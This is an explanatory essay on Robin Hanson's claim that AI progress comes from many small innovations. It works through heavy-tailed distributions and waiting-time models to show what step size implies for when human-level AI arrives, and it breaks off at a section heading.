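# Many Small Innovations or a Few Breakthroughs: What the Size of AI Advances Implies for When Human-Level AI Arrives

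## The argument and where it comes from

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from the next few years to well past 2100, partly because people disagree about how AI improves. Some writers think human-level AI requires one or a few great discoveries, so its arrival date depends on when someone makes them. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, think it will come from many modest improvements. Hanson concludes from this that it is unlikely to arrive as an early surprise.

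AI systems improve in two main ways. Developers can use more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Researchers can also find better methods, and when a new method gives the same performance for less compute, this is called algorithmic progress. Advances of either kind vary in size. A breakthrough is a single advance that supplies a large share of the total gain, or without which the goal can't be reached. An incremental innovation is a modest improvement that matters mainly in combination with many others. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few large advances supply most of the gain, and much of the dispute is over whether AI progress is lumpy.

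### From the 2008 debate to the present

The argument began as one side of a debate between two bloggers. In 2008 Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had previously spent years as an AI researcher, shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky described a scenario called "foom", in which one AI system, initially small and obscure, improves so fast that it outstrips every other power on Earth before anyone can respond. Hanson thought this was possible but less likely than Yudkowsky believed. Returning to the dispute in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he explained why the scenario would call for immediate work. If such a system would appear suddenly, at a time nobody can predict, only work done beforehand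 could help.

The two men never settled the matter. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania's write-up of a later podcast interview, lists posts in which Hanson returned to the subject in 2009, 2011, 2013, 2019 and 2022. Hanson's clearest general statement is from March 2018. He wrote that innovation researchers have found that most of the value of innovation usually lies in many small innovations, and that computer science and AI had so far looked the same. He acknowledged historical exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

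AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, prompted the 2018 post. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without the knowledge human players had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky took its rapid rise as strong evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that one very large earthquake should barely change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed by size, and that one large gain in AI should count for as little, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test using existing data, which was to check whether citations to recent papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, are more concentrated on a few papers than citations in other fields are.

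Hanson distinguished his claim from a related one in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (February 2019). The technologist Eric Drexler had just argued that powerful AI could take the form of many narrow services, often from separate firms, instead of one general agent. Drexler's claim is about how many tasks a single system performs, while Hanson's is about how much a single advance adds. Thousands of small improvements could still produce one very general system, so someone could agree with Hanson and disagree with Drexler.

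The arrival date of human-level AI was a central topic in the interview, which Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts recorded on 5 September 2019. According to the summary that AI Impacts published with the transcript, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. The figure goes back to an estimate he made in 2012, based on what AI researchers said about progress in their own specialties. Bergal (2019) found it noteworthy because AI researchers were giving a number closer to 50 years, and she thought the longer timeline explained much of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk. If human-level AI is centuries away, there is little reason to build a field of study around it now. Hanson compared doing so to having people in the year 1000 work on nuclear war.

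In June 2022, Hanson restated the case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* If AI behaved like earlier broad categories of technology, such as energy or transport, many competing suppliers would sell systems of similar ability, those abilities would rise gradually, and machines would displace people one task after another. He also argued that change within a narrow technology is often lumpy, but the jumps in many narrow technologies come at different times and add up to something smoother. "Mental tasks" are a broader category than energy or transport, so a breakthrough would have to be larger than any in those industries to stand out.

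Hanson's estimate of a century dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. In his 2022 post he gave no year, but wrote that AI made up less than 5% of the economy and had "quite a long way to go" before it could contribute much. His attention has since moved, and the *Archive* page of his blog for autumn 2026 lists mostly posts on cultural drift, the way a society's norms and values wander over time. One title there, *Don't Other AIs* (25 September 2026), does concern AI, but the post opens with the human habit of "othering" (treating some group as alien) rather than a forecast. Quoting the century as his current view without its date would be a mistake.

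### Two conclusions from one premise

Hanson draws two conclusions from the claim that innovation comes mostly in small pieces, and writers on both sides often treat the two conclusions as one.

The size of AI advances matters for takeoff, the course and speed of change once AI nears or passes human level. Hanson argued in 2018 that if progress came in a few large packages, a team that found one might jump far ahead of all the others. If it comes in many small packages, no single find is worth that much, and rival teams stay within reach of each other. Takeoff could still be fast in that case. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it across the world rather than inside one dominant system. Hanania puts the probability that a fast takeoff ends the world at less than 1%.

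The other conclusion is about the arrival date, which the rest of this report covers. Hanson told AI Impacts that almost everyone accepts that the average wait for human-level AI could be long. People worry about the chance that it comes much sooner than the average, and this chance depends on lumpiness. If human-level AI requires only a single discovery that could come in any year, then even an expected wait of two centuries leaves a chance of about one in 200 that it comes next year, which Hanson agreed is high enough to act on. If it requires a very large number of small steps instead, the wait is long and nobody gets there early by luck.

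Either conclusion can hold without the other. Rival teams might stay level with each other and still reach human-level AI within a decade, if the small steps follow quickly enough. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, relies on something close to this view. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a slightly lower bar than human-level AI, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main argument doesn't require a breakthrough. It extrapolates the exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete until they match human performance. He also keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly out of respect for the "outside view", the practice of forecasting from the record of similar cases, which is Hanson's method.

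Small steps do not guarantee a smooth takeoff either. Issa Rice's wiki, under *Lumpiness*, describes a system that needs many small insights but hardly improves until the last one is in place, when its performance leaps. A reader's comment beneath Hanson's 2018 post gives the first nuclear bomb as an example: many small improvements individually left the yield at zero but together produced a 22-kiloton explosion. An observer might have forecast the date of the explosion quite well by counting the finished components, but would have had no warning from the yield alone.

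### The premises of the argument about the date

Put in order, the reasoning that Hanson gave in the interview has four premises:

1. Most of the value of innovation lies in many small advances.
2. AI is no exception.
3. A sum of many small steps takes a fairly predictable time.
4. Much of the distance to human-level AI remains.

Therefore the arrival of human-level AI soon is improbable.

Hanson bases the first premise on the study of innovation in general. He accepts that big ideas exist, but he told AI Impacts that a big idea usually needs many small matching insights before it works. Waiting for those insights spreads the big idea's gains over years, so progress is smoother than a list of famous inventions would suggest.

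The second premise applies this to AI. Hanson supports it with the field's record and with a view of what intelligence is. He was willing to call AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaGo Zero, a lump, but he thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He also said that in industry, schooling and science, most of the value of people's tools comes from many fairly specific ones, and he expects minds to work the same way. If a mind is a large collection of specialised tools, even a big improvement to one tool improves the mind only slightly. Hanson told AI Impacts that to change his view, he would want to see a better architecture (the overall plan by which a system's parts fit together) improve performance by a factor of 10 or 100. He said a 10% gain would be worth having but would make little difference to when human-level AI arrives.

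Premises 1 and 2 are about the size of steps, and the third premise connects step size to time. When a total consists of many small contributions, the lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel, so the time needed to reach the total varies little around its average. Hanson's example was a project that takes perhaps 10% more or 10% less time than expected. If AI progresses this way, no single great discovery could bring human-level AI unexpectedly early, such as next year.

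The argument also needs the fourth premise, because a predictable wait can still be short. If the field had already covered 95% of the ground, small steps would make an early arrival close to certain. Hanson said that "we can roughly guess that we're not almost there". He based this on the views of researchers with long and broad experience of AI, almost all of whom, by his account, said the field was not close. He argued that such people can look at a success like AlphaGo and list the simplifications that made the problem easier, while newcomers are more likely to reason like those in the 1960s who supposed that a machine able to play chess could do anything. In his example of how the third and fourth premises work together, a field that has taken many years to get halfway is far less likely to cover the other half in the next five years than a constant yearly chance would imply.

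The conclusion that human-level AI will not arrive soon is weaker than Hanson's own forecast of at least a century. If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows, but the forecast also requires an estimate of how fast the field is moving. A reader could think a century is far too long and still accept that human-level AI was always unlikely to arrive within, say, five years of 2019.

The main opposing view is that a few insights, each far larger than the usual advance, will take AI past human level. Hanson attributes this view to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its defenders can accept that AI research has produced only small advances so far, because they think intelligence has a simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that discovering it could bring human-level AI with little warning.

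## What it means for innovation to be lumpy

Hanson uses "lumpy" loosely. He applies it to progress dominated by a few large advances, but in a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias he also applied it to innovations whose gain from a given amount of effort varies widely. He does not say how uneven a distribution has to be to count as lumpy, a question raised on Issa Rice's wiki.

Innovation is lumpier when a larger share of the total gain comes from the largest innovations, such as the top 1% or 10% when ranked by the gain from each. A useful measure is the smallest fraction of innovations that together supply half the gain, though there is no natural cutoff between lumpy and smooth.

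Tasks and tools can be lumpy too. Tasks are lumpy if one system can do a wide range of them much more efficiently than several narrow systems could. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects the opposite and argues that the best way to build broad capability is to combine well-focused competencies. Hanson reports that some critics agree that narrow services will come first but expect unified agents to overtake them. Tools are lumpy if a few general ones, rather than many specialised ones, supply most of what a person or machine can do.

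### Number and value

In a 2016 post, Hanson says that big lumps are rare and that most of the value usually comes from many small ones, but the first claim doesn't support the second.

Suppose a publisher brings out 100 books. Ninety-nine of them sell 1,000 copies each and one sells a million, so the bestseller accounts for 91% of the copies. If it had sold 20,000 copies instead, its share would be only 17%. Ninety-nine of the 100 books are small sellers in both cases, so counting the small sellers doesn't show how much of the total comes from the bestseller.

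Most innovations are small under nearly any skewed distribution, so a long list of minor improvements is weak evidence for Hanson's view. His argument depends on small innovations supplying most of the total progress, which is true of only some skewed distributions.

### Two heavy-tailed distributions

Under a bell curve, extreme values hardly affect the total. The tallest tenth of adults, for example, account for only about 11% of all adults' combined height. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are still rare but far more common than under a bell curve, and they can make up much of the total. The heavy-tailed distributions that appear most often in research on innovation are the lognormal and the Pareto.

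A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. How unequal the values are depends on σ, the standard deviation of the (natural) logarithm, whose square is the log-variance. *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) gives the two quantities needed to find a top share: the fraction of items above some threshold, and the amount those items contribute to the average. Each involves the area under a bell curve beyond a certain point, and for the second the point lies σ lower. Dividing by the average gives

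share of the top p = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ runs the same lookup backwards. With a log-variance of 1.3, σ is about 1.14. The top 1% of a bell curve starts at 2.33. Subtracting 1.14 leaves 1.19, and about 12% of the curve lies above that point, so the top 1% of items hold about 12% of the total.

The Pareto distribution, also called a power law, has a simpler rule. If the smallest item has size 1, the fraction of items larger than y is y^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 2, items twice as large are four times as rare. With 1.2 they are only 2.3 times as rare, so very large ones turn up much more often. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916-2019* (2022) uses this rule to derive the share of income that goes to the top earners, and the result holds for any Pareto quantity:

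share of the top p = p^(1 − 1/α)

The formula works only when α is greater than 1. The figures below are calculated from the two formulas, using illustrative parameters that nobody has measured on AI.

| Distribution | Items below the average size | Share held by top 10% | Share held by top 1% | Top fraction that holds half the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, log-variance 1.3 | 72% | 44% | 12% | 13% |
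| Pareto, exponent 2 | 75% | 32% | 10% | 25% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.2 | 88% | 68% | 46% | 1.6% |

Most items are small in every row, but the small items don't always supply most of the total. If "small" means everything outside the top 10%, small items hold 56% of the total under the lognormal, 68% under the Pareto with exponent 2, and only 32% under the Pareto with exponent 1.2.

The answer also depends on what "small" means. If it means below the average size, small items make up 72% of the items under the lognormal but hold only 28% of the total. So two people could calculate correctly from the same lognormal data and still disagree about whether "most of the value is in small innovations".

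An early surprise in AI would have to come from one advance or a handful, so the extreme top of the distribution matters more here than the top tenth. The top 0.1% hold about 2.6% of the total under the lognormal, 3.2% under the Pareto with exponent 2, and 32% under the Pareto with exponent 1.2. Hanson's argument is strong under the first two distributions but weak under the third.

Hanson told AI Impacts that the value of tools follows a power law, and that innovation is lumpy to a similar degree. Under a power law, whether small items account for most of the value depends on the exponent. If the exponent is below about 1.43, the top 10% of items account for more than half.

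Exponents that low are common outside AI. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates an exponent of about 1.3 for the populations of US cities, which means the largest 10% of cities hold about 60% of the total. Its estimate for the wealth of the richest Americans is about 1.1, which would give the top 20% about 86% of all wealth. (The paper prints these as 2.3 and 2.1 because its convention makes the exponent one higher, so anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each one uses.) When the exponent is 1 or lower, nearly all of the total lies in the tail. American family names have an exponent of about 0.9, and the most common 1% of names cover about 75% of the population.

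According to the same paper, real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum value. Choosing that minimum takes judgement. If only the top of the distribution is Pareto, the exponent still shows how quickly the top group's share of the total shrinks as the group gets smaller, but the formula no longer gives the share itself. That share depends on how much the smaller items add up to, and those are the items most likely to be missing from records of innovation.

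Hanson's 2018 test has another limitation, because it compares machine learning with other research fields. Finding that AI is no lumpier than those fields wouldn't show that its progress is smooth, since progress in all of them could be lumpy. The same objection appears on Issa Rice's wiki, as the question of whether the foom argument would hold "even with typical lumpiness". The argument might hold if the typical exponent were 1.2.

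### Gain measured in what?

All of these sums assume that every innovation has a size. That size depends on how we measure it, and changing the measure can change how the innovations rank.

A small example comes from Arimaa, a board game whose inventor wanted it to be easy for people and hard for computers. A commenter on Hanson's 2016 post described a paper on the program that beat the best human player. The program had gained roughly 400 points in a year on the Elo rating scale used in chess. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. If "a couple" means two, those two supplied about 40% of the gain, a substantial share, though neither was a breakthrough.

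Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If the program began at even odds against its opponent and finished at 10 to 1, it gained 400 points, and an 80-point change is a fifth of that gain whenever it comes. Measured in odds, the same work accounts for 6% of the total rise if it comes first, taking the odds from 1 to about 1.6, and 41% if it comes last, taking them from 6.3 to 10.

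A log scale is the natural choice when improvements multiply, as improvements in computing efficiency roughly do, because the measured size of each improvement then doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. But a log scale can hide what users care about, since the last step may be the one that makes a product worth buying even if it is no larger than the others. Conversely, a count of the tasks at which AI beats people could leap while ability rises steadily, if many tasks need about the same level of ability.

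An innovation's money value depends partly on how many people use it. A modest improvement to something everybody uses can be worth more than a dramatic improvement to an instrument few people use. Hanson noted in a 2016 post that innovations also vary in generality. A better washing machine, for example, washes many kinds of clothes better. Citation counts depend on how many researchers work in related areas and on their citation habits. In a note added to his 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field instead of its size, though he thought this unlikely. Every field would then show the same pattern of citations, however lumpy its progress was.

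Years may be the most useful unit for measuring an advance when the question is when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. A doubling of performance counts as one year in a field where performance doubles every year, and as ten years in a field where it doubles every decade. The method requires a reliable past trend, though, and a metric that is still meaningful near human level.

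An innovation's size also depends on the total it is compared with, so Hanson expects jumps in narrow technologies to smooth out across a broad category. His 2016 post contrasted firms with nations, and he thought an AI with near-human competence at almost every economically important mental task would have a range of abilities closer to a nation's than a firm's. A program that plays Go is more like a single product, so on this view an enormous advance in Go could be a minor one for human-level AI.

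Hanson's view of the mind as a large collection of tools rests on the same reasoning, which he put in terms of modules in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). If 100 modules contributed equally and their contributions added up, doubling one module's output would raise the total by 1%. With five modules, it would raise the total by 20%. This arithmetic doesn't hold if the modules depend on each other. An improvement to one that all the others rely on could raise the whole system's output, however many modules there were.

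### What counts as one innovation

The last difficulty is counting innovations. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights). Nearly all of today's large language models are based on it, and people who think AI advances by breakthroughs often give it as their first example.

The transformer combines several smaller innovations. Attention lets the network draw on any part of a text when it processes a given word. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. Researchers had introduced all of these before 2017. The transformer design removed recurrence, the word-by-word processing that earlier language networks relied on, and centered the whole network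 on attention. Researchers have since changed where the normalization goes and how the network keeps track of word order, among other things.

How lumpy progress looks depends on what one counts as a single innovation. Suppose, for illustration, that a field's efficiency improved 256-fold, which is eight doublings, and that the transformer bundle supplied four of them. If the bundle counts as one innovation, it supplied half the progress on a log scale, but if it counts as four innovations worth one doubling each, each supplied an eighth. Histories of AI tend to group the pieces under a famous name, which makes progress look lumpier than it does in an engineer's list of changes.

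Experiments can help separate the effects of individual innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a "Modern Transformer" with a "Retro Transformer", which leaves out the changes made after 2017, and with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before transformers. It also compares the combined gain from all the changes with the product of the gains estimated for each change separately. The separate gains are estimated by ablation, which means removing one component and seeing how much worse the system gets.

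The two figures should match only if the changes work independently, which they often won't. If two changes achieve nothing alone but together make training nine times as efficient, removing either one loses the whole factor of nine. Each then appears to be worth nine, and multiplying the estimates gives 81. If two changes solve the same problem and either would be enough, removing just one does no harm, so both look worthless. Neither case has a correct share to assign to each change, so the shares listed in a table are partly a product of the method.

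This is also a problem for defining a breakthrough as something the goal can't be reached without. If a system fails when any one of its 50 modest components is missing, all 50 count as breakthroughs under that definition. Hanson would call that system a typical case of incremental innovation, because in his account big ideas need many small ones to make them work.

For forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, it makes most sense to count innovations by timing. If the pieces could have appeared separately over several years, they are separate innovations, even if one paper made them famous together. They can fairly be counted as one if they all had to wait for a single idea and then followed quickly, because a forecaster beforehand faced only one uncertain event. The transformer falls between these cases. Its main ingredients were in use before 2017 and the refinements took years, but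 the decision to drop recurrence came in one paper, and some of the later refinements would have had no purpose without that decision.

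## How the size of the steps shapes the arrival date

Hanson gave two examples: a single discovery with a 1-in-200 chance each year, and many small steps that take about as long as expected, give or take 10%. He gave no mathematics, but each example matches a standard model of waiting times, and these models can separate the effect of step size from the effect of his other assumptions. Unless a source is named, the percentages below come from these models, using round numbers chosen for illustration.

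### One discovery

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If human-level AI depends on one discovery, and researchers are as likely to make it in one year as in any other, the hazard rate is constant. With an average wait of 200 years, it is 1/200, or 0.5%.

The chance of going one year without the discovery is then 199/200, and the chance of going two years is that number squared. After t years, the chance of still waiting is about e^(−t/200). The discovery therefore has a 22% chance of arriving within 50 years, even though the average wait is 200 years. Half of all such waits end within 139 years, which is less than the average because a minority of very long waits pull the average up.

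With a constant hazard, past failure doesn't change the chance of future success. If researchers search for a century and find nothing, the chance for the next year is still 1 in 200 and the expected further wait is still 200 years. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) gives the example of a radioactive particle, whose expected remaining lifetime doesn't depend on its age. Few real searches are like this, since people usually learn something from failure, but the model is useful as an extreme case.

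### Many steps

Now suppose that human-level AI requires ten discoveries, one after another, each with a constant hazard and an average wait of 20 years. The average total wait is still 200 years, but for human-level AI to arrive within 50 years, all ten discoveries must happen in a period when two or three would be typical. The chance of that is about 0.03%, compared with 22% when only one discovery is needed.

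This happens because short and long waits partly cancel. A wait with a constant hazard has a standard deviation equal to its average, and the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent waits add. If N steps take an average of M years in total, divided equally among them, each step has a variance of (M/N)². The total then has a variance of M²/N and a standard deviation of M/√N, so its relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 1/√N. The total waiting time follows an Erlang distribution.

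| Equal steps, average total of 200 years | Relative spread | Middle 80% of waits | Chance of arrival within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 21 to 461 years | 22% |
| 10 | 32% | 124 to 284 years | 0.03% |
| 100 | 10% | 175 to 226 years | practically zero |

Hanson's "10% less or 10% more" therefore corresponds to about 100 equal steps, if he meant one standard deviation. But ten steps would be enough to support his conclusion, since they already make an early arrival very unlikely.

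With ten steps, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 40 billion billion that human-level AI arrives in the very next year. Probabilities this small are not credible, because the chance that the model is wrong is vastly larger.

The same arithmetic looks quite different when the average wait is short. Here it is with an average of 20 years.

| Arrival within | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
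| 10 years | 39% | 3% |
| 20 years | 63% | 54% |
| 30 years | 78% | 93% |
| 40 years | 86% | 99.5% |

Many small steps make both an early surprise and a long delay unlikely. Someone who expects human-level AI in about 20 years should become more confident that it will exist within 30 if Hanson persuades them that progress is incremental. Step size determines the spread of possible dates around the average but not the average itself, so incremental progress alone is no reason to expect a wait of a century.

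The ten-step figures also assume that each step can start only when the previous one is finished. If researchers could work on all ten at once, the arrival date would depend on the slowest one. With the same average total of 200 years, the relative spread would be 43% rather than 32%, and the chance of arrival within 50 years would be 0.14%, which is still very low. Adding more parallel steps narrows the range slowly. The spread is still 25% with a hundred parallel steps, compared with 10% for a hundred in sequence.

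### Steps of unequal size

Real advances aren't equal. Suppose they arrive at random moments, at a steady average rate, and each covers a random amount of the remaining ground. Let N be the total distance divided by the average step, and let c be the standard deviation of step size divided by its average. The relative spread of the arrival time is then roughly

√((1 + c²)/N)

The 1 comes from luck in when advances arrive, and c² from luck in how large they are. If all advances are the same size, c is zero and the formula reduces to 1/√N.

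For the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a log-variance of 1.3, 1 + c² is about 3.7. A distance of 100 average steps then has a relative spread of 19%, the same as for 27 equal steps. Step sizes this unequal weaken Hanson's argument somewhat, but a field with hundreds of advances ahead of it would still have a fairly predictable date.

The formula fails when the tail is heavy enough, because no value of c exists to put into it. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 has infinite variance, as Ord notes, and with an exponent of 1 even its average is infinite. When the variance is infinite, the variance calculated from a growing list of advances never settles on a value, because eventually an advance turns up that is large enough to push it higher again.

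When the exponent α is between 1 and 2, averaging still works, but slowly. The relative spread shrinks in proportion to N^(1/α − 1) instead of 1/√N. Halving the spread takes four times as many steps under ordinary conditions, eight times as many with an exponent of 1.5, and 64 times as many with an exponent of 1.2. The largest of N advances grows roughly as N^(1/α). For low exponents, this is almost as fast as the total grows, so the largest advance remains a noticeable share of the total even in a long list.

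Suppose human-level AI is 100 average steps away and an advance arrives every two years, so about 25 advances arrive in the first 50 years. The chance that one of them alone covers the whole distance is about 0.005% under the lognormal, 0.06% under a Pareto with exponent 2, and 1% under a Pareto with exponent 1.2. A heavy tail therefore restores some of the chance of early arrival. The 1% figure is roughly forty times the chance of arrival within 50 years under ten equal steps, though still far below the 22% for a single discovery.

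It also brings back long delays. With an exponent of 1.2, rare, very large advances account for much of the average step size, and most runs of 100 advances contain too few of them. More often than not, the goal is still some way off after the hundredth advance.

### Not knowing the distance

So far we have assumed that the average wait is known. Nobody knows it for AI, and this matters more than the shape of the tail.

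Suppose a forecaster is certain that there are ten steps, but gives even odds to the average wait for human-level AI being 20 years or 200. The chance of arrival within 30 years is then about 47%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the average is 20. With one step instead of ten, the chance is 46%, so the number of steps makes almost no difference at 30 years. By contrast, when the average was known to be 200 years, going from one step to ten cut the chance of arrival within 50 years by a factor of about 800. Even with the average uncertain, the number of steps still matters over the next ten years, when the chance of arrival is 22% with one step and 1.6% with ten.

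More generally, let d be the relative spread of the forecaster's beliefs about the average wait. The relative spread of the arrival time, squared, is

d² + (1 + d²)/N

Having more steps shrinks only the second term. In the example, d is 82%, so going from ten steps to infinitely many reduces the overall spread only from 91% to 82%. Influences that speed up or slow down every step together, such as a funding boom or a war over chip factories, also belong in d, because they don't cancel out across steps.

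Published forecasts are wider than the size of steps alone could explain. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He means roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The top of his interval is 33 times the bottom. The essay also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, which the essay describes as about 1 to 25 years. For ten equal steps with a known average waiting time, the top of the interval would be only 2.3 times the bottom, and for a single discovery it would be 22 times. Both forecasts are proportionally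 wider than even the single-discovery interval, so most of their uncertainty must concern something other than luck in the timing of individual steps.

Hanson conceded the point about distance in the interview. He said that someone who has no idea how close the field is still ends up with a "relatively random" arrival date, however small the steps are. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there are ten steps of 20 years each, and anywhere from one to ten of them could remain, with equal probability. For human-level AI to arrive next year, the field would almost certainly have to be on its last step, a 1 in 10 chance, and complete it within the year, a 1 in 20 chance. The combined chance is 1 in 200, the same as for a single discovery.

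The result doesn't depend on there being ten steps. With 100 steps of two years each, the chance that only one remains falls to 1 in 100, but the chance of completing that last step next year rises to about 1 in 2, so the chance of arrival next year is again 1 in 200. With ten steps, the chance of arrival within 50 years is 25%, slightly higher than the 22% for one discovery. So if we have no idea how many steps remain, small steps no longer make early arrival less likely than a single discovery would. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), found something similar with a more elaborate model. Requiring several achievements lowered the chance of success in the first decades of AI research but hardly changed his forecast for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many were already complete.

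Hanson answered with his fourth premise, that the field is not almost there. Suppose that, with the same ten steps, experienced researchers can rule out every case in which fewer than five remain. The chance of arrival within 50 years then drops from 25% to 3%, and the chance within five years drops from 2.5% to about one in a million. This reply requires the steps to be small, because if a single discovery decides everything, the field can never be halfway there, and no amount of experience could reveal that the discovery is far off.

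Hanson's halfway argument works the same way. Researchers usually date the start of AI to a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, 63 years before the interview. If the field had completed five of ten equal steps in those 63 years and kept the same pace, the chance of completing the other five within the next five years would be about 0.006%. A constant chance of 1 in 200 a year would give 2.5% over the same five years. Hanson was right that the constant rate is far too high, provided that the field is only halfway and doesn't speed up.

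The reply depends on how well researchers can judge the distance left to cover. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their judgement is worthless, in which case anything from one to ten steps could remain. The chance of arrival within five years is then about 0.25%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. It would barely change if there were 20 steps or 50. For near-term forecasts, the most valuable thing to know is therefore how often experienced people misjudge how far away a goal is, and measuring step size more exactly would add little.

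### What years of waiting should change

The models also lead a forecaster to different conclusions when years pass without human-level AI. This table assumes that the average wait from the start is 200 years and that the forecaster can't see how many steps are complete.

| Years already waited | Yearly chance, one step | Yearly chance, ten steps | Expected further wait, one step | Expected further wait, ten steps |
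|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | practically zero | 200 years | 200 years |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.004% | 200 years | 150 years |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.19% | 200 years | 104 years |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 200 years | 55 years |
| 300 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 200 years | 39 years |

With one step, the forecast never changes. With ten, the hazard rate starts near zero and rises as it becomes more likely that only the last step is left. The rate can't exceed 5% a year because the last step takes 20 years on average, so the expected wait doesn't fall to zero once the 200 years have passed.

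For an observer who can count completed steps, the time already elapsed doesn't affect the expected wait. If three steps remain, the expected wait is 60 years, whether the first seven took 80 years or 300. Counting steps also gives warning. In AI Impacts' *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, Bergal takes Hanson's view to imply that if progress isn't lumpy, we shouldn't expect things to happen "without a lot of warning". In the ten-step model, completing the ninth step gives 20 years' notice on average, but this is useful only to people who know that there are ten steps and can recognise the ninth.

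All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the average wait. Ord shows that if the hazard is constant but its size is unknown, the effective hazard falls over time. The effective hazard is the chance a rational observer should assign to the event happening in the next year. It falls because each year without the event is evidence against the higher rates, which would probably have produced it by now. If every rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely at the start, the effective hazard approaches 1/t as the number of years t grows.

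The expected further wait can lengthen as the years pass even if the true hazard is rising. Ord shows this for hazards that grow as any fixed power of time, with an unknown multiplier. The effect fades if the observer can rule out rates very close to zero, and it disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as human death rates do in later life. Ord's examples are books and radioactive isotopes rather than AI, but the mathematics carries over. Someone who doesn't know the pace of progress could reasonably take 70 years of research without a breakthrough as a reason to expect a longer wait, which weakens the argument for short timelines that the breakthrough must be due by now.

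The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule based only on elapsed time. It gives anything that has lasted t years a 50% chance of lasting at least another t. Applied to the wait for human-level AI since 1956, it would put the median arrival date in 2096. But the physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the usual derivations of the rule are flawed and that people should use it only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. A many-step process has a time scale, which is the usual time between steps. Any evidence about that interval, or about how many steps remain, is better information than the age of the field.

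When there are many steps and the distance is uncertain, the updates can be abrupt. For the forecaster who gives even odds to average waits of 20 and 200 years, with ten steps, the yearly chance of arrival is 0.9% after ten years and 4.3% after 20. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by year 40, the yearly chance falls to 0.15%, because the 20-year average now has a probability of only 0.5%. With one step, that probability would still be 14%. A belief in many small steps is therefore easier to test once it comes with a date, while people who expect a single breakthrough can miss their date by decades without much reason to change their minds.

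A forecaster who is unsure which model is right might give even odds to one step and ten steps, each taking 200 years on average. The hazard, which is the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving if it hasn't already, starts at 0.25%, falls to 0.22% after 50 years, and then rises to 0.31% after 100 and about 1% after 200. It falls at first because each early year without human-level AI makes the one-step model less likely, and only a single discovery could have produced it that soon. It rises later as the ten-step process nears completion. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves that in a closely related mixture, of a one-step wait and a four-step wait, the hazard always falls at first and eventually rises, even though neither component has a falling hazard.

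A particular line of research may also never lead to human-level AI. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analysed a search that might fail in this way. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. Before the search begins, each drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the last one has risen to 33%, while the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen from 80% to 33%.

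The same numbers would apply to someone in 2026 who gave current methods an 80% chance of reaching human-level AI within eight years, with each year equally likely. After seven years without success, that person should think arrival in the eighth year more than three times as likely as they did at the start. They should also be much more doubtful that current methods would ever reach human-level AI.

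## What the history of technology shows

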